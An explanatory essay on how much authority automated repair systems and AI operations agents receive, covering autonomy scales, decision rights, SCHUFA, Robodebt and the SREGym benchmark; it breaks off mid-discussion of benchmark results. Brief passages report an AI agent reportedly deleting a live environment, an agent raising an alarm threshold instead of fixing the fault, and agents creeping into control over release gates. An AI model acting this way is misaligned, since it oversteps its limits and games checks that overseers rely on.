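# Autonomous corrective action by machines: when delegated repair becomes delegated decision-making

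## What it means for a machine to correct a fault on its own

A corrective action is meant to return a faulty system to an acceptable state. Machines take many such actions without human approval. For example, a circuit breaker opens, a flight computer damps an unwanted roll, and a data centre moves work off a failing server. In older systems, an engineer set the machine's response in advance. Newer software reads logs, diagnoses the fault and chooses among several repairs, and the people who run it have to decide how much of that work it may complete on its own.

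An ordinary fault in an online shop might begin when its engineers release a new version of the payment service at 14:00. The new code opens connections to the database and fails to close some of them. The database accepts only a limited number of connections, so after twenty minutes some customers get an error when they press "pay". By 14:25, 8% of payments are failing, compared with the usual rate of less than 0.5%.

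The engineers or their software must first detect the trouble by tracking failed payments, open connections and response times. They then diagnose it. The errors began after the release, and open connections are climbing only on the servers that run the new version, which points to the release rather than, say, a rush of customers. Next they choose a remedy. Restarting the servers would close the stray connections, but new ones would pile up within twenty minutes. Raising the database's connection limit would delay the problem by perhaps an hour. A rollback to the state before the release would remove the faulty code, along with everything else the release contained. They carry out the rollback, which takes four minutes. Last, they check whether the failure rate drops to its usual level and stays there. If it does not, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and they start again from the new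 readings.

The corrective loop consists of observing, diagnosing, choosing, acting, and checking. A person or a machine can do all of it, but in most workplaces the two share it.

The loop needs a target state, which is the condition the machine has to restore. A household thermostat is a simple example. When set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when the air at its sensor falls to 19.5 degrees and off when it reaches 20.5, so its target state is a temperature inside that band. The gap between the two figures keeps the boiler from starting and stopping every few seconds. The thermostat cannot judge whether 20 degrees makes sense for an empty house. It also does not deal with causes, so if somebody leaves a window open, the boiler burns more fuel to make up for the lost heat.

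Both points apply to the shop. Its engineers defined the target state as fewer than one failed payment in two hundred and a response within two seconds. The rollback restores that state but leaves the bug in the new code for a programmer to fix. The two figures are also only proxies for what the engineers want, which is for customers to be able to buy things. A payment page could meet both targets by loading quickly and showing a tick, without ever charging the card.

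### Four steps of authority

Suppose the software has reached the right diagnosis and settled on the rollback. Its owners can still give it very different amounts of authority.

At the lowest step, the machine advises. The engineer on duty receives a message at 14:26 with the diagnosis and a recommendation, looks at the graphs and types the command herself. At the second step, the machine acts once approved. The same message comes with a button, and the software performs the rollback when she presses it. If she is away, the errors continue. At the third step, the machine acts unless stopped. The message announces a rollback in five minutes, which goes ahead if she doesn't respond. At the top step, the machine acts and reports afterwards. The rollback begins at 14:26, and she reads about it at 14:30, when payments are working again. Protective schemes in power grids must operate at this step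 because they disconnect generators or customers moments after a line fails, before any operator could press a button.

The largest change comes between the second step, where an engineer must approve the rollback, and the third, where it goes ahead unless she vetoes it, although the two messages look almost alike. If she isn't paying attention, the shop stays broken at the second step, while at the third a mistaken rollback goes through.

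The software is the same in all four versions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build a framework on that observation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an AI agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, and its autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They keep the model, tools and computer fixed, give the agent one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) and vary only the user's role.

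A user acting as an operator plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause the work, but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, such as a login screen, or reaches an action that needs consent. An observer can read the activity log but can intervene only with an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

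The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but this does not undermine its main claim, which is about what designers are free to do. They can make a very capable agent ask before each action, and they can let a weak one run unattended on simple work. Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy but argue that it does not determine it.

### Longer scales

The best-known scale of this kind has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the tendency at the time to talk as if a system was either automated or not.

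In the version that later writers usually print, the person does everything at level one. At level two the computer offers a set of options, at three it narrows them to a few, and at four it recommends one. At five it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, at six it allows a limited time for a veto, and at seven it acts and must inform the person afterwards. From seven up, the levels differ in what the computer tells the person. At eight it informs the person on request, at nine only when its own program selects the event for reporting, and at ten it acts without regard to the person.

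| Step of authority | Closest levels in Sheridan and Verplank | Closest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Acts once approved | 5 | Operator or approver |
| Acts unless stopped | 6 | No exact counterpart |
| Acts and reports afterwards | 7 | Observer |

The match is only approximate. Levels eight to ten have no place among the four steps, because the four steps require that somebody always receives a report, and designers can fail to meet that requirement. The observer's off-switch also differs from the veto at the third step, because it stops all of the agent's activity rather than a single action.

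Users approve actions at both ends of the five roles. The operator's agent asks the user to approve every action it proposes, while the approver's agent works alone for long stretches and asks about the exceptions. An engineer who approves one rollback on a quiet afternoon has a different job from one who approves the thirtieth request of the day. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The table leaves out the collaborator and the consultant, whose roles involve continuing joint work on a plan. A long search for an obscure fault may need such work, but a four-minute rollback does not.

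The four steps are a working simplification. They grade only the moment when something happens to the system and leave out who or what did the thinking before it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with a similar gap in the ten levels by separating four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the shop, software might do all of the gathering and analysing and still have to wait for the engineer to press the button. Critics also complained that the ten levels gave no guidance on design, which, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out, the 1978 report was never meant to give. The four-step scale likewise describes an arrangement without showing whether it suits a given fault.

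### From Wiener to autonomic computing

Concern about machines that act before anyone can step in is older than any of these scales. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, conceded that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, but may do so only long after it has finished its task. An off-switch is of little use to someone who learns too late that they should have pressed it. Wiener compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position.

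Part of Wiener's evidence came from draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of training. That is thin evidence for conclusions about factories or wars, but his argument doesn't depend on the machine being clever. In another example, the managers of a bottle factory program it for maximum output, and the owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

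Wiener had in mind actions that are both fast and irrevocable, and the second condition matters as much as the first. The shop's rollback is fast, but the engineers can reverse it by releasing the new version again, so a mistaken rollback causes little more than a few minutes' delay and some annoyance. A program that deleted customer records to free space on the database would meet both conditions if nobody had kept a copy.

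Four decades later, IBM turned self-correcting machines into an engineering programme. Paul Horn, its head of research, introduced the idea of autonomic computing in a speech at Harvard in March 2001. Huebscher and McCann explain in a survey of the field that the name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts breathing, digestion and pupil size without conscious attention. IBM pursued the idea because corporate software ran to tens of millions of lines, and the company argued that even skilled staff would soon be unable to install, tune and repair it by hand.

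*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), gave the programme its standard design. A component called an autonomic manager is attached to a piece of hardware or software and repeatedly runs four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four use a shared store of knowledge about the system. Together they form the corrective loop under other names, with the check carried out in the next round of monitoring.

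Their worked example is also a bad release. An accounting system installs an upgrade made of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then goes through the log files and a map of module dependencies, infers that one of the three modules is at fault, and sends a ticket to a programmer, who fixes the code. The main action comes before the diagnosis. This works because the system can return to a version that ran properly yesterday without knowing why today's does not, which suggests that some remedies do not need to follow the loop's usual order. The example illustrates a proposal and does not describe a running system.

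Kephart and Chess expected authority to pass to the machine gradually. Software would first collect information for administrators, then suggest courses of action, and later, as the technology improved and people trusted it more, make lower-level decisions and act on them. Administrators would be left to set the goals. Their concern about this arrangement was close to Wiener's. They thought automation would greatly reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in specifying goals, and that such errors would be hard to trace because goals affect a system's behaviour only indirectly. They wanted systems that behave reasonably even when a goal is badly written, but they suggested only extra validation of goals and warnings to the operator, which fall well short of a method.

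### How far IT teams had gone by 2026

Today's successors to the autonomic manager are operations agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that investigate and repair faults in running computer services. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many IT teams have followed the path Kephart and Chess laid out, and that most of those teams have stopped, for now, at the stage where a person must approve repairs before the agent makes them.

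Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, surveyed 330 IT professionals in May 2026 about their use of AI in networking decisions. He gave the results to a TechTarget reporter, and they appear in *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026). Of those surveyed, 1.2% used AI only for alerts, 10% used it only for recommendations, 60% combined recommendations with automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% had AI acting autonomously.

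In his earlier surveys, Laliberte said, responses usually split about 20% for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous action. The newer breakdown has an extra category, so the comparison is inexact. If recommendations and hand-triggered fixes are counted together, that group grew from about 60% to 70%, while autonomous action grew from about 20% to 28.5%. Nearly all of this growth came from alerts, whose decline is by far the largest change in the data. The rise in autonomous action is less certain, because even a perfectly random sample of 330 people would give that figure a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

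The survey is also limited to networking, and a team that lets software reroute traffic may not let it change a payment database. The label "autonomous actions" could mean restarting one wireless access point or reconfiguring a company's whole network. It merges the third and fourth steps of authority, so it doesn't show how many of the 28.5% keep a veto.

Other surveys produce larger numbers by asking looser questions. In a May survey by Omdia, a research firm owned by TechTarget's publisher, 81% of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America named IT operations as an area where they were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents. That figure therefore includes plans as well as working systems. In Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026*, 79% of 200 technology executives reported that they had deployed agents. An article on the same survey, *The End of the Human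 in the Loop*, adds that 60% of the organisations keep a person in the loop and that 57% of the IT leaders expect to take people out of it within a year. Extreme Networks sells networking products and has an interest in that forecast. Its respondents are also senior executives, who may know less than their engineers about what the software is allowed to do.

In Laliberte's survey, 59.7% of respondents said the biggest barrier to autonomous action was trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and grow comfortable with it. Specialists disagree about whether teams need to overcome that barrier. Roy Illsley, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that companies will at some point want the human out of the loop because people slow everything down. He treats the gap Wiener described between human and machine speed as a reason to remove the human. Jonathan Lebert, who leads work on AI for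 IT operations at the consultancy Booz Allen, holds that organisations currently gain most from decision support and can get real value without full autonomy. The 60% who still trigger the fix by hand may keep doing so, or they may later hand it over to the machine, and a single year's survey is not enough to tell which.

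## Where a repair becomes a decision

The four steps of authority grade only a machine's freedom to execute, meaning how far it may carry out an action without a person. Its freedom to choose is separate, and is how far it decides what counts as a fault, which remedy to use and who is left worse off. A machine can have a great deal of one freedom and almost none of the other.

A protective relay on a power line has nearly complete freedom to execute. It measures the current and, if the current stays above a set limit for a set fraction of a second, opens a circuit breaker without anyone's approval. But engineers worked out the limit and the time long before the fault, and the relay has one remedy for one kind of fault on one line, so it chooses almost nothing.

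A credit score is the opposite case. The software calculates the score and sends it to a bank, which accepts or rejects the loan application. On the four-step scale, the software only advises. But if the bank rejects nearly everyone whose score is too low, the calculation determines the outcome, even though the bank formally makes the decision.

The online shop's owners could let the software act without approval but not decide what to do, or the reverse. They might let it roll back, without asking, any release that pushes failed payments above 5%. The software would then be carrying out a choice the owners had already made. Or they might require approval for every action but let the software decide which faults deserve attention and what to propose. An engineer shown only one remedy and a button to approve it would then have little left to choose.

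### The marks of a decision

Five features suggest that a repair involves a decision somebody should answer for. They come in degrees, and a repair may have several.

A repair can become a decision when people disagree about the target state. A thermostat set to 20 degrees causes no dispute in a house whose owner lives alone. In an open-plan office, some staff are cold at 20 degrees, others are hot, and the finance director would prefer 18. If the building's software resets the temperature according to the complaints it receives, it is choosing whose preference to follow, and probably favours whoever complains most.

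A repair also becomes a decision when the possible remedies put the loss on different people. When power stations fail and demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. Unless operators or relays quickly disconnect some customers, more power stations may shut down and everyone may lose power. There are few alternatives to disconnecting somebody, but cutting off the northern district or the southern one may restore the frequency equally well, so the engineering does not determine which district loses power.

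Some remedies are irreversible, so all the care has to be taken before the action. Restoring the shop's database from last night's copy might bring payments back, but it would erase the orders placed since then if no other record of them existed. Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly chose a similarly drastic remedy in December 2025, when it deleted and rebuilt a live computing environment.

A repair may also affect people who neither run the system nor use it. When a navigation app relieves a motorway jam by sending drivers through a village, it shortens their journeys but adds noise for the villagers, who have no setting they can change to prevent it.

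The last mark is a change to the standard by which people judge the repair. Suppose the shop tells its software to end the alarm about failed payments. The software could fix the payments or raise the alarm threshold from 0.5% to 10%. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) draws this distinction for the automated pipelines that test and release new code. An agent with "data-plane authority" can write a patch or rerun a test, while one with "control-plane authority" can change the pipeline's own rules, such as approval gates, release policies and the thresholds that trigger a rollback.

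None of the systems they examined could change those rules without human approval. They drew on a selection of research prototypes and vendors' public documents, so companies may have looser arrangements internally. They also warn that an agent's authority can grow in small steps. A team might let an agent write patches, then edit the pipeline's instructions, then adjust a threshold. Each step may look reasonable, but together they move control over releases from human reviewers to the agent.

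The shop's rollback shows these signs only weakly. Everyone wants payments to work, the engineers can release the new version again, and the alarm threshold stays the same. These are better reasons to let the software act alone than the speed of a rollback.

### Formal and real authority

A person can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They argue that real authority depends on information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will not if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. Their examples include shareholders who have little control over their board and a president who controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

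Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for her. They can carry out one project or none. At first all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. The notation is short:

- B is the principal's profit from the project she would like best, and b is the agent's private benefit from the one he would like best.
- α is the share of B that the principal can expect if the agent's favourite goes ahead. It measures how well his preferences serve hers. β is the matching share of b for the agent if her favourite goes ahead.
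- E is the probability that the principal learns what every project is worth, and e is the probability that the agent does.
- g_P(E) and g_A(e) are the costs of the effort each puts into finding out.

When the principal holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

and the agent's is

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e).

The first term in her payoff covers cases where she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers cases where only the agent is informed, which gives him real authority. He proposes his favourite, and she approves it because αB is better than nothing and she might do worse by choosing blindly.

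Invented figures show how much this can matter. If B is 100, α is 0.6, e is 0.9 and E is 0.2, the principal makes an informed choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the agent is informed and his proposal goes through. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act. The principal's expected profit, before the cost of her effort, is 20 + 43.2, or 63.2. If she studied the projects well enough to be informed half the time, and the agent's effort stayed the same, it would rise to 77.

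She may still have good reason not to. She puts in effort up to the point where

(1 − α·e)·B = g_P′(E),

with the gain from a little more study on the left and its cost on the right. With the figures above, the left side is 46. If the agent's preferences come closer to hers, so that α rises to 0.95, it drops to 14.5. A more trustworthy agent thus gives his supervisor less reason to look for herself, and she will be less informed when he does propose something bad.

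An engineer who approves an operations agent's repairs can lose real authority in the same way. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a night shift with forty alerts has both. In their model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance, unlike automation bias, which is a failure to check enough. Telling the engineer to be more vigilant won't help much if she lacks the time or data to form her own view.

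The model fits software imperfectly. It favors delegation in large part because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. A program does not reduce its effort for that reason, so this advantage of handing over formal authority largely disappears. The model also assumes that the subordinate either knows every payoff perfectly or knows that he knows none of them. An operations agent can be confidently wrong, so approving its proposals without checking them is more dangerous than in the model.

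Aghion and Tirole also point out that formal authority can be useful even when the principal is uninformed. In a variant of their model, one of the relevant projects would cause the principal a loss, and the agent can supply evidence that she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. The engineer could likewise demand proof that a proposed repair deletes no orders, even if she cannot tell whether it is the best repair available.

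In another arrangement, which resembles the fourth step of authority, the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, though doing so takes effort. She steps in only when the better alternative is worth more than the effort of reversal, so smaller mistakes stand. How many stand depends partly on how easy the designers have made it to undo an action.

### When a score counts as a decision

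Credit agencies have tested the gap between formal and real authority in court. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency that only supplies a score can argue that it makes no decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued this in the dispute that led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA.

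A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions on contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

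The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a person's probability of repaying. It was undisputed that the processing was automated. For the third condition, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. They concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit.

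The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank held formal authority and the agency held most of the real authority. The court applied the legal duties to the agency as well.

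The automated decision is therefore prohibited, even if the person does not invoke the prohibition, unless it is necessary for a contract with them, national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or they explicitly consent. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid authorisation, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

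A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank follows it almost mechanically and advice when another weighs it against payslips and savings. The court set no percentage at which advice becomes a decision, and an agency may not know how heavily each client relies on its score.

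A second judgment, in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025, concerned what the affected person may learn about an automated decision. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable people to understand which of their data was used in the automated decision, and how, according to heise online's news report *ECJ*.

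Regulators have since applied these principles. Datenschutz notizen reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, and that the Hamburg authority issued a decision on the same principles that year. PwC Legal connects the two CJEU judgments with SCHUFA's 2026 reform of its score.

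Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The broad restriction now applies mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company may fully automate most other significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. If an employee merely confirms what a score implies, that may therefore not count as meaningful involvement, though the SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts.

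### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a corrective system, which became known as Robodebt, on the records of people who had received welfare payments. The supposed fault was that recipients had under-reported their wages and been overpaid. The target state was a payment that matched the person's entitlement, and the remedy was a demand for the difference.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people connected with the scheme, describes how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual earnings from the tax office and spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, it inferred under-reporting and invited the person to prove otherwise. If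 the person did not, it demanded repayment of the benefit attributable to the inferred earnings.

A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. When that average is compared with her reports, she appears to have A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in every fortnight on benefits, although she received exactly what she was entitled to.

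Anyone with irregular work could end up in her position. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging effectively assumed people earned a steady income all year. Students were especially unlikely to do so, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. He told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about the mistake in 2017 and had thought then that "they can't possibly have done that".

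The system acted without an official approving each inference. It resembled the third step of authority, at which a machine acts unless stopped, except that the person who had to stop it was the one who would pay. Stopping it often meant finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to compel their production, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

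The initial plan covered 866,857 instances of possible overpayment over three financial years, according to an extract from the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia published. One person could account for several instances. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The agency responsible, now called Services Australia, notes that it used averaging to calculate some of the programme's debts, so the number of averaged debts differs from the scheme's overall reach.

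The government had early warning that the method was unlawful. According to findings that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the Department of Social Services advised against averaging before a cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015. The proposal to the committee left out both the averaging and the legal obstacle. Public criticism led to a pause in January 2017. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it complied with the law. It ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

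That November the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. According to The New Daily (2023), a 2020 class action settlement was worth A$1.2 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, often produced inaccurate results and caused suffering to recipients and their dependants. Holmes was equally critical of the institutions that should have stopped it. In her preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), she finds that the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the office coordinating government legal services and the appeals tribunal did not present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

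In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during the preparation of the cabinet submission and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not send either official's case to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several of which concern automated decisions. It called for a clear path for people to seek review, plain-language notices that automation is in use, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit such systems.

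Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether that human would have helped depends on what they were allowed to question. An official who only checked each demand against the averaging rule would have found the student's debt correctly calculated and approved it. The student needed someone with the authority to reject the rule, or at least to look at her payslips.

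The scheme also had most of the features of a decision. It made recipients bear the consequences of missing evidence, and it affected their families too. Refunds could not undo the distress. Most importantly, it changed the standard from what a person had actually earned in a fortnight, as the law required, to whether she could disprove an average.

### Whether there is a line

One objection is that every repair involves a choice, so no line separates repairs from decisions. Even for the relay, an engineer had to choose a current setting, knowing that a low one will sometimes cut off customers needlessly and a high one risks damaging the line. The shop's rollback also involves a choice. If the faulty release also made the payment page work for blind customers, removing it restores service to most people but takes it away from blind customers.

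The usual reply is that a choice fixed in advance by an accountable person differs from one a machine makes at the time. Suppose a grid company lists the districts it will disconnect in a shortage. A hospital can ask for an exemption, a regulator can question the order, and a manager has to defend it. When the grid's frequency falls, the relays carry out a choice that people had a chance to contest. If software ranks the districts during the emergency, the same district may lose power for the same hour, but its residents can object only afterwards, and perhaps nobody can tell them why their district was disconnected first.

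The reply does not depend on the advance choice being better. A district on last winter's list may be disconnected even though a dialysis clinic has since opened there, whereas software with current data might spare it. But people can object to a list before it causes harm, and a person must answer for it. A society may reasonably accept some worse outcomes in exchange.

Robodebt is a harder test because the software made almost no choices and only applied an averaging rule that people had fixed in advance. But the proposal to cabinet left out the method, so ministers could not scrutinise it, and the Ombudsman received misleading answers about its legality. The scheme therefore met only half of the reply's condition. Fixing a rule in advance offers little more protection than letting the machine choose if the rule is hidden from the people who should examine it.

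The distinction between a repair and a decision is useful even though, as the objection holds, it is one of degree. The CJEU drew a workable boundary for credit scores by asking how banks use them. For corrective systems, the corresponding facts are how much is left to decide when the fault appears, and whether someone with the authority to do so decided the rest where others could challenge it.

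By that measure, an operations agent told to "restore the service" has far more freedom to choose than a relay, even if it must ask before every action. Its owners have not told it whether it may lose orders to recover faster, or block some customers to keep the site running for the others. They can decide both questions beforehand and record the decisions in writing, with the name of whoever made them. If they don't, the agent will make these choices in the repair it proposes, and the engineer on duty may approve the repair without noticing them.

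## Finding the fault, and what happens when the diagnosis is wrong

An engineer who approves an agent's repair is usually also relying on the agent's diagnosis. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for operations agents, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which helps in judging a diagnosis. A fault is a root cause, such as the shop's code that never closes its database connections. It produces errors, which are abnormal behaviour inside the system, such as the growing number of open connections. If the errors spread until users notice them, the result is a failure, such as the message customers get when they press "pay". A symptom is any error or failure that an engineer or a program can observe.

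Symptoms can appear far from their cause because programs depend on one another. Suppose the shop's stock-checking service uses the same database as its payment service. If the payment service takes all the database connections, the stock service fails as well, and its logs fill with errors even though its code is fine. An engineer who starts with whichever service reports the most errors may repair the wrong one.

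*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from a test system modelled on a social network. One component kept running out of memory and crashing. Its configuration allowed 256 mebibytes, but every new copy received only 16 because a separate rule rewrote the limit as the copy started. Restarting the component would have produced another copy with the same 16-mebibyte limit.

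The cause can also be gone by the time anyone investigates. In one SREGym problem, the parts of a hotel-booking system wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief strain on the processors makes replies late. Each late reply sets off retries, which keep the system too busy to reply in time. The strain passes but the congestion continues, which engineers call a metastable failure. An investigator who arrives ten minutes later can no longer see the processor strain that started it.

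### Why most alarms can be false

Some symptoms are not real. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a false reading from one sensor activated the flight-control software MCAS. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare.

Suppose one check in 1,000 meets a real fault, and the detector is 99% accurate both ways. It raises an alarm in 99% of the checks that meet a fault and stays silent in 99% of those that don't. In 100,000 checks, 100 meet a real fault and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 find a healthy system, but 1% of them, or 999, set off an alarm anyway. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real:

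P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

A program that restarted a server at every alarm would therefore do so needlessly about ten times out of eleven. Catching more faults barely helps, since only 9.1% of alarms would be correct even if the detector never missed a fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of correct alarms to about 50%.

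A second check can help even more. If an equally accurate detector examined the 1,098 alarms, it would confirm 98 of the real ones and about 10 of the false ones, so roughly 91% of the confirmed alarms would be real. This assumes the two detectors' errors are independent. If both read the same broken sensor, the second adds almost nothing.

Software companies now sell AI models for this second look. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog built its model to examine alerts before an engineer starts work, and trained it to run cheaply enough to investigate earlier and more often. Earlier investigation may catch faults sooner. But if it also takes in more harmless alerts, real faults will make up a smaller share of the alerts the model examines, and the model will have to rule out faults more reliably.

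### How SREGym tests a diagnosis

SREGym tests whether an agent can find the cause of a failure and repair it in a live system. Each of its 90 problems contains a real failure, so it does not include false alarms. The system runs on Kubernetes, software that starts the many programs behind a large online service, assigns them to machines and restarts them. SREGym introduces a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk, and gives the agent measurements, logs, records of individual requests and a command line. The agent submits a written diagnosis, attempts a repair and declares when it has finished.

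A language model scores the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions. Three cover whether the agent located the right component, three whether it identified what went wrong there, and three whether it judged the extent of the damage correctly. A diagnosis needs seven yeses to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time. Software then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

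Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem. Two combinations used Stratus, a research agent designed for this work, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The other two used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. They also repeated the tests with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

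Each cell in the table shows the percentage without noise, then the percentage with noise. The last column covers only the runs in which the diagnosis was wrong.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run | Repaired despite wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 | 61.5 / 44.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 | 21.7 / 24.6 |
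| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 | 54.1 / 60.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 | 34.6 / 39.1 |

Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repair in 40.4% to 78.5%. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for all four combinations of agent and model, by ten points or more for three of them. Repair rates changed by less than two points, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, where the rate fell by 17 points.

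Clark and colleagues trace much of the trouble to agents settling on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus diagnosed a low memory limit in another component, while Claude Code diagnosed a fault in the tool that records requests. In another problem, the fault was a wrong database password. One agent repeatedly mentioned the password command as a possible cause but still diagnosed a memory shortage.

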